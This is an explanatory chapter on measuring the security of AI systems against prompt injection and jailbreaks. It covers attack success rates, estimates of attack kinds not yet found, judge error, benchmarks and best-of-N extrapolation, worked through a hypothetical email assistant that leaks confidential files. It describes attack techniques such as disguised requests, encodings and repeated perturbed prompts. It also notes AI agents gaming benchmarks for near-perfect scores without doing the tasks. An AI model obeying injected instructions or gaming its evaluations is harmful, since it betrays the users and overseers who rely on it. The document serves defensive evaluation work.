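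The method includes the goals that no strategy reached, because leaving them out makes a system look easier to break than it is. Nasr and colleagues report that the search needed a median of 20 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 against GPT-5 Mini, both with MELON. These medians cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded within 800 queries, so they understate the typical effort, especially for GPT-5 Mini, where more searches failed.

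Queries are a poor unit for comparing people with programs, because a program may send hundreds of messages while a person is thinking about one. For human attackers, the hours an expert needs to get past a safeguard are more informative, and the company can compare them with the value of a file. Suppose it hires five specialists for up to 40 hours each. Three get a file out after 6, 15 and 30 hours, and two fail within the 40 hours. Averaging the three successes gives 17 hours, which is too low because it leaves out the two who failed. The company should record those two as "more than 40" and use the median of all five, which is 30 hours.

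Such a figure needs a description of the conditions, because a specialist who has read the filter's documentation may need far less time than one who has to guess that there is a filter. A specialist with a good AI system may need even less.

### Estimating what the search has missed

A team that keeps finding successful attacks also needs to know when it has found most of the kinds there are. Software testers estimate this with a method borrowed from codebreakers. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, to estimate the probability of seeing something that had never come up before.

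Suppose the company runs a much larger campaign than its first test and collects 500 successful attacks. (At the original success rate of 2%, this would take about 25,000 messages, though testers who rewrite their failures should need fewer.) The testers sort the 500 successes into classes by the trick involved, such as a fake notice from the IT department or a request hidden in a table. They find that 15 classes contain exactly one attack. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next success belongs to a new class is:

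f<sub>1</sub> / n = 15 / 500 = 3%

Here f<sub>1</sub> is the number of classes seen once and n is the number of successes.

The reason is that, if the 500 successes are shuffled, the last one is the first of its class only if it is the only one of its class, which is true of 15 of the 500. So the last success has a 3% chance of belonging to a new class, and the next success should have about the same chance. A class that accounts for a share p of successes turns up exactly once in n successes with probability n × p × (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. Summing this over all classes and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, which is the probability that success number n is the first of its class.

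The 3% is a share of successes, so if 2% of attack messages succeed, new kinds of success make up about 0.06% of attack messages, or six in 10,000. The estimate doesn't give the number of missing classes, which could be one that accounts for 3% of successes or 300 that account for 0.01% each.

The estimate is also rough. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n. With 500 successes, this guarantees a typical error of less than 4.5 percentage points, a limit larger than the 3% estimate itself. The real error is probably smaller, but chance could easily have made the count 8 or 22 instead of 15, giving an estimate of 1.6% or 4.4%.

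The testers' choice of classes matters more. The estimate is 0% if they put every attack in one class called "prompt injection", because no class then has exactly one member, and 100% if they treat every difference in wording as a new class. They should set their rules for sorting attacks before they see the result. A reasonable rule might put two attacks in the same class if the same fix would stop both.

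### The same attackers and the same methods

The shuffling argument works only if the order of the attacks doesn't matter, so the next success must come from the same source as the first 500. Böhme therefore limits the guarantee to inputs that the testing program could generate, and assumes that its way of choosing them doesn't change much. The company's 3% is a forecast of what these testers would find next if they carried on as before, and it doesn't cover what a rival with other ideas might find.

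If somebody had sorted the first adversary's wins against the Go program KataGo into classes, for example, nearly all would have gone into one, and the estimate for new classes would have been close to zero. That estimate could have been a good forecast of the same adversary's next games, but it would not have revealed the ring attack.

Automated attacks on language models may have the same problem. The search program that Nasr and colleagues used tried encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and various disguises, but they noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. A low estimate based on its successes might mean only that the program had exhausted its existing strategies.

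Repairs also change the source. If the company blocked every class it has found and attackers carried on as before, only the 3% would still get through, and the success rate would fall from 2% to 0.06%. But attackers would notice that their messages had stopped working and try something else, so they would find the missing classes faster than the estimate suggests.

Even a single search, if done well, adapts to what it has already found. Software testers have studied this with fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Some fuzzers keep each input that reaches a new part of the code and make variations of it. Böhme tested the estimate on such a fuzzer, with six programs and a total of 8.2 months of running time. He found that the estimate became more accurate as the tests accumulated, even though the fuzzer was adapting its inputs.

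A later paper, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for greybox fuzzers. The chance of hitting a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, so early results understate how productive the rest of the campaign will be. An engineer who trusted the estimators might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

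Something similar happened when Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel. The model that wrote the attacks did badly at first. Midway through its training, a few of its attempts partly worked, and it then improved quickly until it found a precise attack. A team that stopped just before those partial successes would have seen a long run of failed attacks and thought the defence was strong.

The estimate can also be too high when each test counts towards many classes, as Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. One run of a program might pass through a thousand pieces of code, and if no other run has reached them, it adds a thousand to f<sub>1</sub>. In their example, the estimated probability after 100 runs is 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one class seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. On real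 programs, someone who relied on the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much testing time before stopping.

The company's testers could make the same mistake with an email that combines a fake system notice, an encoded address and a request in Portuguese. If they record each trick separately and all three are new, the email adds three to f<sub>1</sub>, but they should count it only once.

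### When to stop

A team that recalculates its estimate every evening and stops the first time it drops below 3% will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the team checks it.

Li and colleagues' method works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next test is below 10%. In one simple version, each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each new kind multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10% or more, the game is at best fair to the gambler, who has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting money. So if the money reaches that level, the team can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.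 Reaching it takes 32 tests in a row without a new kind of failure. A single new kind costs the gambler 90% of the money, so the method spreads the stake over bets of different sizes and starting times.

A test of the method used records of 5,001 sessions of real work by coding agents. About a fifth of the sessions looked like failures at first, and a language model sorted the failures it confirmed into 538 classes. Showing that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took an average of 3,045 reliably labelled sessions. Using a cheaper, imperfect labeller for part of the work reduced the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. These numbers are large for a threshold of one session in ten because there were many rare kinds of failure.

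This method suits ordinary use better than attacks. It assumes that the tests are independent samples of the work the system will do, or that the testers know exactly how the tests differ from that work. The company could use a random sample of old mail to look for accidents, such as sending a contract to the wrong Anna, but it has no such sample of what future attackers will write.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the same idea from situations that testing never covered to those it covered too rarely. If only three of its test emails were in Portuguese, the company can't conclude much about the office that gets Portuguese mail every day.

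The company can use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when one team's search for attacks has become unproductive. If the team's last few hundred successes have added almost nothing new, the rest of the budget is probably better spent on different people or on a program that works differently. If a new team quickly finds a class of attack the old one never saw, the old estimate was too narrow to rely on. If several teams with different methods stop finding anything new, the company has better grounds for stopping. It should record who searched, with what knowledge and tools, and for how long, so that a later reviewer can tell which kinds of attacker nobody imitated.

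## Measuring how often attacks succeed

A search for attacks can show that the email assistant fails, but not how often. To measure that, the company needs a test in which it chooses the attempts beforehand and counts every result, including failed attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) is easy to calculate from such a test, but it is harder to say what the rate means or whether comparing it with another rate is fair.

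*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Its main example is jailbreaking, but most of the argument applies to any red teaming that produces a rate.

### What the rate estimates

Suppose 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years on a new drug. Doctors use that result to estimate the three-year survival rate among future patients who take the drug. Statisticians call this unknown rate the estimand and the trial's 65% an estimate of it.

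An ASR is also an estimate, but many studies don't define its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues propose defining it with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

| Part | What it specifies | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion, s | What counts as a success | The contents of a confidential file reach an outside address because an incoming message asked for them |
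| Goal distribution, D | What attackers want, and how often they want each thing | One of the company's confidential files, with every file equally likely |
| Conditions, C | What the attacker knows, can use and can spend | An outsider sends one email per file and doesn't rewrite it, with the filter on |

The estimand is the probability α that an attack succeeds:

α = P(s = 1), for a goal drawn at random from D and an attack under conditions C

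The criterion s is an ideal verdict, such as one an expert would give after carefully applying the company's policy. The person or program that scores the test only approximates s and may get some cases wrong.

Changing any part of the threat model changes the estimand. If the company decides that outsiders want salary lists more often than old delivery schedules, α may rise or fall even though the assistant hasn't changed. An ordinary threat model can list both goals, but a probabilistic one also needs their frequencies. The company doesn't know the real frequencies, so it has to assume some and write them down.

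A precise definition of a successful attack can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The rate of such responses would be easy to measure accurately, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

### Comparing like with like

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are worth comparing if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare their estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate). The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

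Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues compared attack success rates (ASRs) that were not comparable, much like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Huang and colleagues tested their own jailbreak method against GCG, a gradient attack that adds gibberish to a request. They reported an ASR of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B chat.

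GCG revised its gibberish over 500 steps, and the model then gave one response to each finished prompt. Huang's method collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 89% roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 does. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses would be:

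1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 98%

Huang's method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from these two numbers. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the different gibberish strings it produced during its search.

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova's team checked this on two sizes of Llama 2 chat with the same 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. One setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its next token. The success rate for single responses stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

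Raising the temperature can increase the share of requests that succeed at least once in many responses without changing the single-response success rate. In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and 80 never do, so the success rate is 20% whether each request is sent once or 49 times. At a higher temperature, the 20 easy requests succeed 88% of the time and the other 80 succeed 3% of the time. The single-response rate is still 20%, but over 49 responses each easy request is almost certain to succeed at least once, and each of the others has a 78% chance. On average, about 82 of the 100 requests succeed at least once.

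In their last experiment on repetition, Chouldechova's team used no jailbreak. They sent each of the 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a goal as reached if any of about 50 attempts worked, but had sent the unaltered request only once as a baseline. Their best jailbreak scored 88% on Llama 2, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable either. Still, a jailbreak that reaches fewer than 60% of its goals in 50 attempts is unimpressive if sending the plain request 50 times does better.

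When a vendor quotes an attack success rate (ASR), the company should ask how many attempts per goal the rate is based on. The company's own single-attempt rate is not comparable with ASR@N, the share of goals reached at least once in N attempts.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. A model may seem more vulnerable to requests for adult content than to requests about crime only because the adult-content requests in the test were easier. The comparison would make more sense if both sets came from real user requests, because it would then measure how often the model gives each kind of unwanted answer in use.

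### Test requests and judges

Even when estimands match, a test can measure them badly, for example because its test set doesn't represent the goals. When Chu and colleagues sent each unaltered request once, the judge recorded a success for 31% to 52% of them, depending on the model, and for up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

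They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something, such as produce campaign materials, so a model could answer "yes, what is the campaign about?" without producing any. The company would make the same mistake if some of its test files were marked confidential but already on its public website.

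The judge can also be wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. On average, the observed ASR is:

observed ASR = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

Chouldechova's team give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected measured ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. More of the judge's mistakes on the second system are then false alarms, which raise the measured ASR.

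In another study the team cites, changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. With a judge that followed fixed rules, the rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Unless the judges defined success differently, at least one of them must have been badly wrong about at least one of the models.

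The judge's errors can also depend on the attack. A string of gibberish may cause a model to write nonsense that the judge misclassifies as a harmful answer, which inflates the attack's measured success rate. Using the same judge throughout therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

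Repeating a test can also mislead. If the developer of the company's model trains a new version on the old test messages, that version may pass the test without being any safer against new attacks. A fair comparison sometimes needs different tests. The office that receives Portuguese mail needs attack messages in Portuguese, but the company should define a leak the same way for both languages.

### The email assistant's 300 attempts

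Suppose the developer updates the model behind the email assistant, and the testers write 300 new messages, each asking for a different confidential file chosen at random. They send each message once. The attack is static, as in the first test.

An ordinary program can check whether a confidential attachment went out, but the assistant might also copy part of a contract into the body of a message. The company therefore has a language model judge the outgoing mail. The judge flags 9 of the 300 attempts. Employees read those nine and confirm three. In the other six, the assistant did something harmless, such as sending a public price list. The attack success rate (ASR) is 3/300, or 1%.

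When a test of 300 attempts produces only three successes, chance has a large effect on the measured rate. The standard exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9% for the true rate. If the true rate were 2.9%, the test would produce three or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.2%, the test would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time.

The company's first test had an ASR of 2%, from 10 successes in 500, which is twice the rate measured after the update. The interval for the first test is about 1.0% to 3.6%, and a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The two tests also used different messages, and the new ones may have been weaker. To find out whether the update helped, the company should run the old and new versions on the same fresh messages.

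If none of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the ASR would have been 0%, but the true rate could still be above zero. At a true rate r, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − r)<sup>300</sup>. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%

The company could then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This bound is one-sided because a test with no successes needs no lower limit. For larger tests with no successes, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

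Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same overall chance of success under the stated conditions. Suppose the 300 messages were only 100 different texts, each sent three times, and the assistant always treated the same text the same way. The three successes would then be one text that worked three times, so the test would have one success in 100, with an interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. With no successes, the upper bound would be 3% instead of 1%. Less obvious similarities, such as many messages built on the same fake invoice, can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

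The interval also accounts only for random variation, so it doesn't cover a switch to adaptive attacks, which raised the success rate from 1% to more than 95% in some published tests.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Employees can easily read nine flagged messages. They couldn't read all the flagged messages from a test of a million attempts, so the company might then correct the rate statistically. Rearranging the equation for the observed ASR gives:

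corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

To use this, the company has to measure the judge's two error rates on messages whose correct verdict it already knows. It has 100 real leaks from the first test, when the testers switched the filter off. Suppose the judge flags 90 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Suppose it also flags 20 of 1,000 outgoing messages that employees have confirmed as harmless, a false-positive rate of 2%. The observed rate in the new test is 9/300, or 3%, so:

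(3% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) ≈ 1.1%

The estimated leak rate of 1.1% is slightly higher than the 1% from human review because the employees read only the messages the judge flagged. A judge with 90% sensitivity misses one real leak in ten, so three confirmed leaks suggest about 3.3 in total out of 300.

When successes are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were 1% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be about 2.2%, and if it were 3%, the corrected rate would be zero. Chance adds uncertainty even if the company knows the judge's error rates exactly. The 95% interval for 9 flags in 300 attempts is about 1.4% to 5.6%, which becomes 0% to 4.1% after correction. Reading the flagged messages gives a much narrower interval, so it is worth doing whenever practical.

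The formula has its own independence assumption, which is that the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the attack really succeeded, and not on other things such as the language of the message or the kind of attack. The messages used to measure the error rates must also resemble those in the test. The 100 leaks from the first test may not resemble them, because attacks that work without a filter could produce more obvious leaks. If an attacker gets the assistant to encode a contract, the judge may miss nearly every case, and the formula will then give a rate that is too low.

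### A standard benchmark and its "Resilience Gap"

The company could also consult a public benchmark, a fixed test that many people apply to many systems. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops such tests, released a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe how it works for text:

1. Send the system 1,200 harmful requests, covering 12 kinds of hazard such as violent crime and breaches of privacy.
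2. Rewrite every request using each of a set of publicly known jailbreak tactics, such as role-play or an unusual encoding, and send those too.
3. Have the same automated judge mark every response as violating or non-violating.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap, which is the percentage of responses to plain requests that are non-violating minus the same percentage under attack. Across 39 text models, the average fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of about 19.8 percentage points. Thirty-five of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack than on plain requests.

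The gap between a system's scores on plain requests and under attack doesn't show how well it did in the first place. For sexual content, the gap was 6.4 points, the smallest of the 12 hazards. But the models scored lowest under attack in that category, at 52.87%, because they had already done badly on the plain requests. A buyer who looked only at the gap would think this was their strongest category.

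The grades also need careful interpretation because they depend on how a system compares with a reference system. In the results published in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the "Good" band extends to 23.1% violating responses.

The benchmark also gives every tactic equal weight, although a real attacker would use the ones that work. Goel and colleagues found that all but one tactic cut at least one system's score by more than 30 points, while the least effective tactic made almost no difference on average. Adding more weak tactics would therefore reduce the average drop in scores without making any system safer.

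Judge errors make the gap uncertain. The team tested the judge on 921 items to which they had applied the attack tactics. The judge passed 17.1% of the violating responses and flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. These error rates can't also hold for the plain requests. A judge that flags 29.7% of acceptable responses and even more of the violating ones should flag at least 29.7% of all responses, but it flagged only 20.1% of the responses to plain requests. Applying the correction formula to the plain requests therefore gives a negative rate, about −18%.

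The judge must therefore have raised false alarms less often on plain requests, and some of the gap may reflect this difference. If its sensitivity was the same for both sets, but it wrongly flagged 5.2% of acceptable responses to plain requests and 29.7% of those under attack, the observed scores would fit a true violation rate of about 19% in both cases. This is an extreme possibility, and unlikely given how well jailbreaks work in other studies, but the published error rates alone don't rule it out. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't accurate enough for a final version, though they consider its signal stable enough for grading.

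The test also uses only single messages in English and attacks that don't adapt to the system. It measures jailbreaks, not prompt injection, so even a perfect score would be little help in judging the threat to the email assistant.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the gap as a direct quantitative input to risk analysis. Goel and colleagues are more cautious and state that the grades do not assess risk, partly because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The company could use the benchmark to choose between two models, but it would still need its own test.

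Newer work addresses some of these problems. MLCommons (2026) has published a method for testing single-message jailbreaks that starts by classifying them, to make the tests easier to reproduce and defend. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has launched a benchmark that, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost is easier than a success rate to compare with what the attacker stands to gain, although it also depends on which attacks the testers know.

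### The objection that there is no security meter

In *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning argues that benchmarks do not measure security. It says they test narrow performance and that publishing them often contaminates them, since developers can then train on the answers. The institute cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

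The institute also distinguishes a model's skill at security work from the model's own security. A model might be excellent at finding flaws in other people's programs and still obey an instruction in a stranger's email. Gary McGraw, one of the institute's founders, makes the same distinction in Fortune (2026).

The deeper objection is that security depends on how all the parts of a system work together, and a test of the model covers only one part. The email assistant's safety also depends on the filter, the files the assistant can open, the program that holds attachments and the employees who approve them.

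The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when people concentrated on one common kind of bug and on breaking into finished programs. Over the following decades, engineers also began to examine code and system designs, and then to assess how organisations build software. One result was the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study of what firms do to secure their software, first published in 2009. The institute expects a similar approach to work for AI, and recommends managing risk through good assurance processes in the meantime. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the institute's report in *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), a post that reproduces its summary.

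Under such a process, someone at the company might have to review every change to what the assistant can read or send. A reviewer would notice the danger of letting the assistant open web links. Testing with the 300 emails would not reveal this danger, because none of them contains a web page.

The company can reply that its 1% figure was meant only to estimate how often one unmodified email from an outsider gets a confidential file out of a particular version of the assistant, with an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. Someone else can repeat the test, dispute the judge's decisions or show that the emails were too easy to resist. A test can support this claim because it is much narrower than "this assistant is secure".

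Checking that a company followed a good process doesn't replace measuring how often attacks succeed. A record that the company reviewed and installed its filter doesn't show how often attacks get past it. McGraw, in *BSIMM*, describes the model as a reflection of what firms do, not a how-to guide. Knowing what other firms do doesn't show that their practices work. The institute accepts that even good processes won't provide a security meter.

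The objection still holds when people quote the rate without its conditions. A manager who hears "1%" may tell customers that the assistant is "99% secure", which the test doesn't support. The objection also holds once the rate becomes a target. If the team keeps adjusting the filter until the same 300 messages fail, the rate will fall to zero, but the assistant may be just as vulnerable to new messages. The company can reduce this problem by hiding some test messages from the people who build the filter and replacing those messages regularly.

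A harder objection to answer is that nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers. The company chose the goals and conditions in its threat model, and the testers wrote the messages. More attempts would narrow the interval around the success rate under those choices, but would not show that a real outsider will behave as the company assumed. The company therefore still needs the design review to decide what the assistant may read and send. It can use the measured rate to check whether a particular safeguard works against the attacks it has tested.

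## Estimating success over many attempts and in rare cases

The company's 1% attack success rate comes from a test that sent one email per confidential file. An outsider who fails on Monday can write again on Tuesday, or have a program write a thousand times. ASR@N describes what such a person achieves. If one goal has a chance θ of falling to each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

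1 − (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup>

ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all the goals.

### The same average from two different assistants

Suppose each email requesting a file has exactly a 1% chance of success, whichever file it is. Someone who sends a hundred emails requesting the same file will then get it 63% of the time, and someone who sends a thousand will get it almost every time.

But the 1% is an average over 300 files, and the chance may differ between files. The assistant might send out an old delivery schedule fairly readily and a salary list hardly ever. Suppose the chances follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. A Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β), which here is 0.1/10, or 1% again. Just over half the files would then have a chance below one in 10,000 per email, while about 2% would have a chance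 above one in ten.

| Emails per file | Files leaked if all chances are equal | Files leaked if chances follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

In the last column, each further round of emails obtains fewer new files, because the easy ones have already leaked and most of the others are very hard to get.

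The company can't tell these two assistants apart with its test, because with one email per file, both would leak three files out of 300 on average. It would have to try the same files repeatedly, for instance with 100 emails for each of 100 files. Either assistant would leak about 100 times in those 10,000 emails, but the leaks would involve about 63 different files with the first assistant and about 22 with the second.

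How much the company gains from uneven chances depends on what the outsider wants. An outsider who needs one particular contract may find that it almost never leaks. But someone who would accept any confidential file can ask for a different one, picked at random, in each email. Each email then has a 1% chance of success with either assistant, so an outsider who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one file.

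### From an observed pattern to a formula

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, attacked models by sending a harmful request again and again, with random changes to its letters and capitals, until one version worked. The success rate rose along a regular curve:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N<sup>−b</sup>

The constants a and b depend on the attack, the model and the judge. If b is 0.5 and an attack achieves half its goals within 100 attempts, it achieves about 71% within 400. Researchers could extend a measured curve this way, but they couldn't explain its shape or predict b.

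Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive such a curve from uneven chances. They call their method SABER, and its derivation has four steps:

1. A goal with success chance θ is still unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup>.
2. The chances follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, which gives each value of θ a weight proportional to θ<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>β−1</sup>.
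3. Averaging (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup> with these weights only adds N to the second exponent. The result is another integral of the same form, with an exact value: 1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N).
4. When N is large, the second fraction is close to N<sup>−α</sup>, so 1 − ASR@N ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N<sup>−α</sup>.

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to non-integers. The last step is easy to check for α = 1, where the second fraction is exactly 1/(β + N), which is close to 1/N when N is much larger than β.

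An informal argument also gives N<sup>−α</sup>. After N attempts, the goals on which every attempt has failed are mostly those with a per-attempt chance of success below about 1/N. In a beta distribution, the share of goals with a chance below a small x is proportional to x<sup>α</sup>, so substituting 1/N for x gives N<sup>−α</sup>.

A small α therefore means that many goals are nearly unbreakable. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 79% of the unbroken goals still unbroken when α = 0.1, but only 10% when α = 1. One passage in the paper associates a small α with fast growth in risk, which contradicts the formula. When ASR@N is close to 100%, the formula reduces to the 2024 pattern, with α in place of b.

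### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To use SABER, the company would send n emails for each file, count the successes per file, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. It could then extend the measured result:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)<sup>α</sup>

In the uneven version of the assistant, 78% of files are still safe after 100 emails. Multiplying by 0.1<sup>0.1</sup>, or 0.79, gives 62% at 1,000 emails. The predicted share of leaked files is therefore 38%, and the exact figure is 37%.

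Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three jailbreak methods, two models and two automated judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per request so that they would have true values to compare the predictions with. Then they predicted ASR@1000 from a random sample of 100 of those attempts per request.

SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. (These figures are averages of the 12 rows in the paper's main results table. Its introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, and a later passage gives 1.8 against 9.4.) The baseline treats the success rate observed for each request as the true chance of success. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the baseline predicts that 1,000 attempts would fail too, even though the real chance of success on each attempt might be one in 500.

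SABER's largest error was about six percentage points, a prediction of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, and in a safety estimate, understating risk is worse than overstating it. Feng and colleagues list this bias as an unsolved problem.

In their data on attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text beat random changes to letters and capitals when each had one attempt. The fitted distributions imply success rates of about 27% for the trained model and 15% for the random changes. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The trained model was very good at some requests and almost useless on others, so extra attempts helped it less. A company facing persistent attackers would defend against the wrong attack if it ranked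 the two by their single-attempt success rates.

Assuming a beta distribution is convenient, but the distribution passed the paper's statistical checks in only nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, unusually many requests succeeded almost never or almost always. A beta distribution also gives every goal a chance of success above zero, so the formula implies that an attacker eventually achieves every goal. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a share π of the goals can't be achieved, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. If the company removes the assistant's access to the payroll folder, obtaining the salary lists becomes one of these goals. The company should base π on facts like that, because it can't tell from 100 failed emails whether the chance of success is zero or one in a million.

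A company with a limited budget also has to decide whether to try more files or to try each file more often. With about 800 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got an average error of 2.98 points when they tried 80 requests ten times each. The error was about 3.4 or 3.5 points when they tried 40 requests 20 times each or 159 requests five times each. The company's own test was at one extreme, with 300 files tried once each. Such a test can estimate the average chance but gives no information about α.

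### What developers publish

Some developers' system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model, now report prompt-injection results by number of attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. The last column below shows what 15 independent attempts would achieve if every scenario were equally easy to attack.

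| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 attempts if chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three measured figures are below the equal-chance figures, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The comparison between developers is less certain because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include some.

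The same card reports a test in which an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding tasks and 0.54% in tasks where the model operates a computer's screen. These rates are almost identical, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of 14 computer scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, it would have broken about two thirds of the scenarios in both groups. The 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all from one scenario. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be one badly exposed file among many that are hard to get, and the company could move that file.

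A single pooled rate hides this. In an earlier test of browser use, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with improved safeguards. That rate could come from one or two successful attacks in every environment, or from every attack succeeding in one environment out of 70 and none in the others. OpenAI disclosed even less for GPT-5.5. According to VentureBeat, it published one robustness score, 0.963, for known attacks on one kind of task.

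Results at three or more attempt budgets are enough to apply the formula roughly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for very strong attacks of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Going from ten attempts to 100 reduced the unbroken share from 66.4% to 37%, which implies an α of about 0.25. If the pattern continued, 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time, but this figure is extrapolated from two points and gives only a general impression.

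An attack's chance of success can depend as much on the kind of task as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. A company therefore can't assume that a success rate measured on coding tasks also applies to email.

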